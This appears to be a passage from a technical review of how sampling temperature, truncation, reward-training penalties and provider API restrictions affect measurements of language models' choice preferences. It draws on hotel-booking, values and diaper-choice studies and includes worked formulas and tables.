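Didenko and colleagues gave eleven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, short scenarios, each with two defensible options. They ran each scenario repeatedly at $T = 0$ and at the temperature the model's vendor recommends. A model's score is the share of its answers that favour one end of a scale, either from obedient to emancipative values or from sacred to secular values.

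The models' rankings at the two settings had a correlation of 0.966 on the emancipative scale and 0.989 on the secular scale. With eleven models, that is equivalent to about four swaps between adjacent models on the emancipative scale and about one on the secular scale. No model's score changed significantly on either scale.

An average score can hide large changes in individual splits. Suppose that at $T = 1$ a model chooses the emancipative option 80% of the time in 60 scenarios and 20% of the time in another 40, for an average score of 56%. With greedy decoding, it always chooses that option in the first 60 scenarios and never in the other 40. Its score rises only four points, to 60%, although every 80/20 split has become 100/0.

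The significance test could easily miss this. The researchers used a paired Wilcoxon test, which in this example would compare 60 increases of 20 points with 40 decreases of the same size. The p-value would be about 0.05 before correction, but correcting for 22 comparisons (eleven models on two scales) requires a p-value below about 0.002.

The test has a better chance when most scenarios lean the same way. Didenko and colleagues cite a warning by Miller that greedy decoding can bias an average score, with an example in which the expected score rises from 2/3 at $T = 1$ to 3/4 at $T = 0$. These figures fit a set of questions where the probability $p$ of the counted answer has density $2p$, so high probabilities are more common than low ones. At $T = 1$, the average is

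$$\int_0^1 p \cdot 2p\,dp = \frac{2}{3}$$

Greedy decoding gives the counted answer whenever $p$ is above one half, as it is for three quarters of the questions. With 112 scenarios on each scale, a shift of this size would have a roughly even chance of reaching significance after the correction. Since none of the 22 comparisons reached significance, it is unlikely that most of the models have such a broad, lopsided range of splits at $T = 1$, provided their recommended temperatures are close to 1. The models could still have nearly unanimous choices, or moderate splits that lean one way on some questions and the other way on others.

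Agreement between repeated runs would help distinguish these cases. At $T = 0$, repeated runs of each of the twenty models in the main study agreed between 91.7% and 100% of the time, with a median of about 99.5%. Similar agreement at the recommended temperature would mean that choices are nearly unanimous there too, while a sharp drop would mean that many preferences are moderate and only looked stronger under greedy decoding.

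Didenko and colleagues warn that models' scores can change even when their ranking is stable. In their data, changing the model's role, for example from acting on someone's behalf to judging someone else's behaviour, moved the average score by up to 22 percentage points, even though the rankings agreed more than chance would predict. As the example above shows, preference strength in individual scenarios can also change even when the score is stable.

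### Price sensitivity in hotel bookings

Kireyev asked language models to choose between two New York hotels and reply with only "A" or "B". Each of the 450 pairs had four versions with different prices and other details, and each version appeared in both orders, giving 3,600 answers per model. A logit model estimated how price, review score, star rating and other attributes affected the choice. Its intercept accounted for any constant tendency to choose the first hotel.

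The main experiment used greedy decoding with 28 models. To check the effect of decoding, Kireyev reran seven of them at $T = 0.7$ with a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 40. Five of the seven had nearly always picked the first hotel under greedy decoding, and the other two, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B, were controls. In the table, a more negative price coefficient means greater price sensitivity. Pseudo-R² measures how much the attributes help predict the choices, with 0 meaning not at all. The shares at $T = 0$ include some three-option tasks.

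| Model | First hotel chosen, T = 0 | First hotel chosen, T = 0.7 | Price coefficient, T = 0 | Price coefficient, T = 0.7 | Pseudo-R², T = 0 | Pseudo-R², T = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100.0% | 99.3% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Mistral 7B | 99.5% | 98.9% | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 98.5% | 52.2% | −0.01 | −0.17 | 0.002 | 0.031 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.2% | 91.4% | −0.59 | −0.69 | 0.029 | 0.037 |
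| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.2% | 89.2% | −0.55 | −0.73 | 0.022 | 0.040 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.2% | 58.9% | −1.33 | −2.51 | 0.216 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3 4B | 22.7% | 17.8% | −1.59 | −1.42 | 0.131 | 0.114 |

The first and third rows show that greedy decoding can hide differences in preference strength. Under greedy decoding, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B both picked the first hotel almost every time. With sampling, Llama still picked it 99.3% of the time, but Qwen3 0.6B picked it only slightly more often than the second hotel.

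If Qwen3 0.6B's log-odds were about the same in every task, a 52.2% share at $T = 0.7$ would correspond to 51.5% at $T = 1$. But the pseudo-R² of 0.031 at $T = 0.7$, though small, implies that differences between the hotels moved the log-odds much more than the slight preference for the first hotel did. With such log-odds, the one-token formula predicts that greedy decoding would pick the second hotel in roughly 40% of tasks. It did so in only about 2%, so the formula can't account for both the greedy result and the result at $T = 0.7$. The discrepancy could come from several spellings of "B", since greedy decoding ignores their combined probability, from text before the letter, or from a difference in the software.

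The Gemma 3 4B result is also hard to explain. Doubling one hotel's price divides the odds of choosing it by about 2.5 at $T = 0$ and by about 5.7 at $T = 0.7$. Random sampling should make choices depend less on price, but here they depend more on it, and the change is many times larger than the standard error of 0.12.

Truncation can't explain the increase either. A top-p of 0.95 makes sampled choices more like greedy ones, so it should bring the coefficient closer to its value at $T = 0$. It also removes only answers with a probability of 5% or less, so it can change the result in any one task by at most five percentage points. The top-k of 40 should have almost no effect on a choice between two letters.

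Price seems to have gained weight relative to the other attributes in Gemma 3 4B's choices. Kireyev instead describes the change as one of scale, in which the model weighs everything more heavily but keeps the same balance between price and quality. If every coefficient had grown by a factor of 1.9, the pseudo-R² should have risen from 0.216 to about 0.43, assuming normally distributed differences in fitted utility. It rose only to 0.280, which corresponds to an overall increase in scale of about 20%. Sampling may therefore have changed what the model appears to prefer as well as how strongly.

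### Why fitted strength may not follow 1/T

Qwen3 4B's price coefficient changed in the expected direction, but only from −1.59 to −1.42. A simple $1/T$ rule would make the coefficient infinite at $T = 0$. The measured coefficient stays finite because answers also vary with details that Kireyev's main choice model leaves out, such as the neighbourhood. Two pairs of hotels that are equivalent in the model can therefore get different answers even under greedy decoding.

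As an approximation, suppose these unmodelled influences are random and unrelated to price. If the true effect of price on the log-odds at $T = 1$ is β, the fitted coefficient is about

$$b(T) \approx \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{T^2 + s^2}}$$

where $s$ expresses the size of the unmodelled influences as an equivalent temperature. When $s$ is zero, this is the $1/T$ rule. When $s$ is large, changing the temperature makes little difference.

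Qwen3 4B's two coefficients imply an $s$ of about 1.4. If that is right, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would increase its fitted price sensitivity by only 16%, even though it would double the log-odds in every individual task. The estimate is rough, since the coefficients differ by little more than their standard errors. The formula can't explain Gemma 3 4B's results, because under the formula the coefficient never grows as the temperature rises.

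The same reasoning applies to studies that combine answers from different wordings, personas or contexts in one fit. If the winning option depends on the prompt, a 60/40 split can occur even when the model answers each prompt the same way every time, so lowering the temperature has no noise to remove. Prompt format can also have a larger effect than decoding. Presenting the hotels as JSON records shrank Qwen3 4B's price coefficient from −1.56 to −0.39, with greedy decoding in both cases.

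Choices can also be too one-sided for an ordinary change in temperature to have a visible effect. In the country experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared life expectancy for 105 pairs of countries. In 104 of them, the same country won every decision that was consistent across both orders. Lowering the temperature can't make such results more lopsided, and if the logit gaps are large, the temperature would have to be far above 1 to make them less so. This explanation fits factual comparisons better than close subjective ones, where changes in strength should be easier to see.

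Reasoning before the answer is another possible cause, since temperature then affects the reasoning as well as the answer. Trhlik and colleagues repeated the country experiment with Llama 3.3 70B without reasoning. The share of decisions that agreed across both orders rose from 81.6% to 87.7%. The number of significant differences between contexts rose from 22 to 41 of 60, a higher count than at any temperature they tested. Didenko and colleagues found that turning on reasoning left 90% to 97% of choices unchanged in five models, so reasoning may often have little effect on which option wins. Neither result shows how reasoning changes the effect of temperature, which would require varying both in the same experiment.

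Experiments with fewer of these complications fit the formula better. In both Foster's letter game and the diaper study, the splits shifted in the predicted direction.

Finally, hosted models may not apply the settings as a researcher expects. Didenko and colleagues quote Anthropic's documentation, which warns that even a temperature of 0 does not give fully deterministic results. They also cite a test by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which 1,000 runs of a large open-weight model at $T = 0$ produced 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical once the company used software whose calculations don't depend on which other requests the server is processing. This variation is usually small in a one-token choice, but it can reverse a close one. In a longer response, a single changed word can lead to a different argument.

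## Whether any setting shows the model's own choice distribution

When a choice split changes with the decoding setting, a researcher has to decide which split to report. The decision would be easier if one setting showed the model's own choice distribution. Sampling at $T = 1$ without truncation is the usual candidate, but there are also arguments for greedy decoding, for the settings used in commercial products, and for asking the model how likely it is to choose each option.

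### Sampling at T = 1 without truncation

At $T = 1$ with the full vocabulary, the software draws each token with the probability the network computes. Sun and Zhang call this "unbiased sampling".

Pretraining gives a further reason to favour it. At this stage, the developer adjusts the network to predict the next token in a large body of text, and the loss for each token is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave it. Suppose that in some context "A" comes next a fraction $q$ of the time and "B" comes next otherwise. If the network gives "A" a probability of $p$, the average loss is

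$$L(p) = -q \ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to $p$ is $-q/p + (1-q)/(1-p)$, which is zero only at $p = q$. A network that minimises the loss therefore reproduces the frequencies in the text. If $q$ is 0.8 and the network has learned that frequency exactly, the loss is 0.500 at $T = 1$, 0.615 at $T = 0.5$ and 0.544 at $T = 2$.

A temperature of 1 is special only because developers compute the training loss at that temperature. If they divided the logits by 2 during pretraining, the network would learn logits twice as large, and sampling at $T = 2$ would reproduce the distribution of the training text.

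It is less clear how a split learned from text relates to preference strength. An 80/20 split could arise because 80% of writers always choose the kayak and the rest always choose the horse, or because every writer likes both and picks the kayak four times out of five. A perfectly pretrained model would give the same split in both cases. Sun and Zhang mention that a model could learn its probabilities in either way, from the choice shares of different consumers or from how strongly similar consumers prefer one option.

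### Reward training and the penalty weight λ

Developers train chat models further after pretraining, which is called post-training. In one common method, they reward responses that people or a scoring program rate highly, and penalise the model for moving away from the version it started as. For a single prompt, let $\pi_0(y)$ be the starting model's probability of answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ the trained model's probability and $r(y)$ the reward. Training tries to maximise

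$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \lambda \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows the more they differ. The developer chooses λ, the weight on this divergence.

The probabilities must add up to 1, so the maximisation needs a Lagrange multiplier, ν. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

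$$r(y) - \lambda \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - \lambda - \nu = 0$$

The terms λ and ν on their own are the same for every answer. Subtracting the equation for B from the equation for A removes them and leaves

$$\ln\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \ln\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} + \frac{r(A) - r(B)}{\lambda}$$

The new log-odds are the old log-odds plus the reward difference divided by λ. Halving λ doubles the reward's contribution, much as halving the temperature doubles the log-odds. The table shows the splits at $T = 1$ for two starting models when the reward for A is 0.5 higher than for B.

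| Starting split (A/B) | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 71/29 | 80/20 | 92/8 | 99.6/0.4 |
| 27/73 | 38/62 | 50/50 | 73/27 | 98/2 |

In the second row, changing λ changes which option is more likely. Temperature can't do this in a one-token choice, because it divides the whole log-odds, while λ divides only the part that comes from the reward. If the starting model gives A and B equal probability, λ and temperature are interchangeable. The log-odds at temperature $T$ are then $(r(A) - r(B))/(\lambda T)$, so a model trained with λ = 0.5 and sampled at $T = 2$ gives the same split as one trained with λ = 1 and sampled at $T = 1$.

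If the reward comes from a Bradley-Terry model of human comparisons, a reward difference is the log-odds that a rater prefers A. Suppose raters prefer A 80% of the time and the starting model chooses it half the time. Training with λ = 1 reproduces the raters' split, but λ = 0.1 raises their 4-to-1 odds to the tenth power, or about a million to one. A researcher would see unanimous answers at $T = 1$, even though the raters' preference was moderate.

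The formula describes the best possible distribution for one prompt, and real training may stop well short of it. For longer answers, $y$ is the complete response, so the share of A is a sum over all responses that end in A. If training never rewarded a kayak over a horse, the reward difference is zero and the formula predicts no change from the starting split. But the network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on other questions could still sharpen this choice.

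Some experiments show that later training changes sharpness at $T = 1$. Buchanan and Foster deliberately changed it by training copies of Llama 3.1 (8B) towards κ values of 1, 2 and 4. A copy that hit its target exactly would split its choices 73/27, 88/12 or 98/2 between two portfolios one unit of utility apart. They point out that their method differs from training on human comparisons, so their result is evidence that training can change sharpness, but not of how it usually affects commercial models.

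Other training has the opposite effect. In the experiment by Nutter and colleagues, training Qwen3-14B directly on invented documents roughly halved its decisiveness score.

Song and colleagues' gamble study gives indirect evidence that chat training sharpens choices. The only substantial violations of transitivity came from chat and instruct versions of Llama, and such violations are easier to produce when choices are further from an even split. However, these versions may also have differed in their rankings or position bias, and the study didn't isolate the effect of reward training. A more direct test would be to read the label logits of an open-weight model before and after reward training, then regress the new log-odds on the old ones. A slope above 1 with little scatter would indicate sharpening, while a lot of scatter would indicate that the preferences themselves had changed.

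One can still defend $T = 1$ by saying that the trained network is the model, whatever value of λ produced it. This position is consistent and gives a definite answer to how often that network picks A, but it works less well for measuring preference strength. Suppose a developer divides every logit by 2 inside the network and tells users to sample at $T = 0.5$. Users would get the same distribution of answers as they previously got at $T = 1$, but an 80/20 split at $T = 1$ would now be 67/33. A researcher who measured strength at $T = 1$ would conclude that the preference had weakened.

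### Greedy decoding

Greedy decoding avoids this problem, because dividing all the logits by 2 doesn't change which is highest. It also fits the view that a model has one preferred answer to each prompt and the software adds the randomness. Buchanan and Foster note that this randomness vanishes as the temperature approaches zero, and that the choices then show only the ranking.

This ranking doesn't show how strong the preference is. Sun and Zhang illustrate the problem with two possible reactions to a price cut by Pampers. In one, the probability of choosing Pampers rises from 0.49 to 0.51, and the greedy choice switches from Huggies to Pampers. In the other, the probability rises from 0.01 to 0.49, and the greedy choice is still Huggies. A researcher who sees only greedy choices would detect the change of 0.02 and miss the change of 0.48.

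Averaging greedy choices over many prompts makes the score somewhat graded again, but the score then measures how often the winner changes between prompts. A model that slightly prefers the kayak under every wording scores 100%, while one that strongly prefers it under only two of three wordings scores 67%.

Repeated greedy runs can still differ on hosted models, as they did in the test by Thinking Machines Lab. Sun and Zhang also mention causes of variation such as how a provider routes requests. This variation can produce a choice split at $T = 0$, but that split is a poor measure of the model's probabilities. Suppose small numerical differences between runs shift the log-odds by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 0.05. A choice with true log-odds of 0.02, which is practically even, would then split about 66/34. A choice with log-odds of 0.2, which would split 55/45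 at $T = 1$, would give the same answer more than 99.99% of the time. The size of these splits would also change if the provider changed its hardware or software.

Low temperatures can also make some models malfunction. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends a temperature of 1.0 because Gemini 3's reasoning is "optimized for the default setting". It warns that lower values may cause looping or worse results, particularly on complex mathematical and reasoning tasks. A preference that appears only in greedy runs of such a model might reflect faulty reasoning.

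### The settings that users meet

Someone who wants to predict what a hotel-booking assistant will recommend should measure its choices at the product's own settings. If those settings turn an 85/15 preference into 100/0, customers will never see the minority option, and a measurement at $T = 1$ without truncation would give the wrong forecast.

The measured strength therefore depends on the product as well as the model. Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* lists a default temperature of 1.0, top-p of 0.95 and top-k of 64. If the software applies these defaults to a one-token answer, every preference of 95/5 or stronger will appear unanimous. For open-weight models, the defaults also depend on the program that runs the model.

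Effort level now matters as well as temperature and truncation, because many recent models reason before they answer and developers use this setting to control how much. According to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, the default effort is medium for Opus 5.5 and was high for Opus 5, and Opus 5.5 tends to reason more than Opus 5 at the same level. Running both models at their defaults or at the same effort level therefore doesn't ensure the same amount of reasoning. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 can skip reasoning on simpler requests, according to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide*, so a study that asks it about hundreds of pairs could mix immediate answers with reasoned ones.

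### The model's stated odds

A researcher could ask the model how likely it is to choose each option instead of inferring preference strength from how often its answers vary. One reply could then give an estimate even for a preference so strong that hundreds of sampled choices would all agree. Temperature can still affect the estimate because the reply is sampled text.

In the diaper study, GPT-4o's stated chance of buying Pampers predicted its choices poorly. The average stated chance ranged from 42% to 49%, a difference of at most 0.28 in log-odds. The price coefficient fitted to its choices implies a change of about 6.9 in log-odds between 25 and 40 cents, so its choices responded to price about 25 times as much as its stated chance did.

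No change of temperature easily explains the difference. Below 30 cents, GPT-4o almost always chose Pampers, yet it estimated the probability of doing so at less than one half. Unless some of the remaining probability was for buying neither brand, an option it never chose, its stated odds favoured the other brand. Changing the temperature only rescales the log-odds, so it can't reverse which brand is favoured.

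This may be because the two questions call for different information. When asked for a probability, the model may estimate what shoppers in general would do, with each brand close to half of the market, but when asked to choose, it may weigh the prices it was given. The test covers one model and one product, so newer models may do better. Researchers can compare stated odds with repeated choices on a few pairs before relying on the odds for the rest.

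### Strength at a stated setting or across several

Under all of these candidates, measured preference strength depends on decisions by the developer or the researcher. $T = 1$ is best suited to studying the probabilities one network computes, and the deployment setting is best suited to forecasting a product's behaviour. A comparison of preference strength between models needs the sampling settings as well as the split, as in "80/20 at $T = 1$ without truncation". A ratio of two utility differences, such as β in the portfolio task, does not need a reference temperature in one-token choices.

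Researchers can also report the split as a curve over several temperatures. For a one-token choice with one spelling per label, the curve adds no information, because the split at one temperature determines the split at all the others. The curve is more useful when the model writes text before answering. The table compares a one-token choice with the earlier invented example in which the model begins with one of two openings. Both favour A 56/44 at $T = 1$.

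| Share of A | T near 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-token choice | 100% | 62% | 56% | 53% |
| Choice after one of two openings | 0% | 41% | 56% | 58% |

A study that sampled only at $T = 1$ would report the same mild preference for A in both cases. As the temperature falls, the first preference strengthens but the second reverses, because in the second case the model favors A overall only if it uses its less common opening often enough. The question of which value in the second row is the real preference may have no answer, but the whole row shows how the choice changes with temperature.

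### What providers now allow

Researchers can no longer produce such a curve for many commercial models. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on 16 April 2026, returns an error for non-default sampling settings. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), the same restriction applies to Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, and can apply to Haiku 5.5. In August, Anthropic also removed temperature, top-p and top-k from its Python library's methods for sending messages. Some older models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, still accept these settings.

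Google's guide for Gemini 3 recommended a temperature of 1.0 but allowed other values. Google has since deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k, which have no effect in Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Google says that future generations of Gemini will return an error if a request includes them.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 allow sampling settings and log-probabilities only when reasoning effort is "none". GPT-5.6 also offers that level. According to OpenAI's guidance for the GPT-6 series, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna support "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. If the earlier rule still applies, researchers can neither change the temperature of those last two models nor read their token probabilities. A user-made table in the forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix* lists earlier reasoning models, such as o3-mini and o4-mini, as generally allowing no sampling parameters.

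An ignored parameter can do more harm than an error, because the researcher may not notice. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to models from many companies, says it silently ignores these parameters for Claude Sonnet 5. A paper could therefore report $T = 0$ for answers that the provider sampled at its default. A researcher who compared Gemini 3.6 Flash at "$T = 0$" and "$T = 1$" would find almost identical utilities, and could wrongly conclude that its preferences are robust to temperature.

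Twenty answers to one close question are usually enough to detect whether the temperature setting has an effect. If the model splits 60/40 at the default setting, the chance that twenty independent one-token answers all agree is about 0.004%. A similar split at a nominal temperature of 0 suggests that the setting had no effect, although numerical variation could also produce one if the options are nearly tied.

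Providers have also made one-token answers harder to obtain. Reasoning is always on in Claude Opus 5.5, so every choice comes after text that the researcher didn't request. Researchers could previously use prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's reply themselves, for example "I choose Option", so that the next token had to be the letter. Google's newer models and Claude Haiku 5.5 reject requests that use prefilling.

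### Watermarks and repeated answers

Anthropic's new text watermark might affect the assumption that repeated answers are independent. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the software normally uses a random number to choose between suitable words, but with the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice. This makes no visible difference across varied text, because the preceding words keep changing.

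In a preference study, the researcher sends the same prompt many times. If the watermark applied to the answer letter, and if the words before that letter were the same each time, every run would reuse the same randomness. Twenty runs on a pair with an 80/20 preference could then all give the same answer. Across many such pairs, that answer would be the favoured option in about 80% of pairs and the other option in about 20%. The average over many pairs would still be correct, but each pair would look unanimous.

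This is an inference from how the method works, and nobody has demonstrated the effect in a preference study. Anthropic says the watermark does not act where only one word is right, and the words before the answer letter may vary if the model writes out its reasoning first. Researchers can check for the problem by testing whether repeated answers agree more often than independent draws would. Anthropic began watermarking Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 in November 2026, so results from before and after that date may not be comparable. On Sonnet 4.6, text sampled at a non-default temperature might not carry the watermark, which would complicate comparing temperatures on that model.

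### Comparing models at hidden settings

If the temperature is fixed, researchers can compare preferences within one model without knowing its value. They can use ratios of one-token log-odds and the ranking of preferences from weakest to strongest, because neither depends on the temperature, unless truncation has made some answers unanimous.

Comparisons between models are less reliable. Suppose one model splits 90/10 and another splits 80/20 on the same one-token question. If the first provider samples at $T = 0.5$ and the second at $T = 1$, the first model would split 75/25 at $T = 1$, so the second has the stronger preference at a common temperature. Unknown temperatures also affect comparisons of average confidence, decisiveness and every other statistic that depends on κ/T. For models that reason before answering, a researcher can't correct the result even if the temperature is known,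 because the formula for one-token choices doesn't apply.

A provider could also change a hidden setting without changing the model's name. If the temperature fell from 1 to 0.8, the log-odds of every one-token choice would rise by 25%, and a researcher who repeated a study would see all the preferences strengthen. The researcher could not distinguish this from an update to the weights that increased κ by 25%.

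Log-probabilities could separate the two explanations, provided they describe the distribution before temperature is applied. Dividing the log-odds they imply by the log-odds of the sampled answers gives the temperature. For example, if the log-probabilities imply an 80/20 split and the model answers 94/6, the hidden temperature is about 0.5. Many models don't return log-probabilities, so researchers can't run this check on them.
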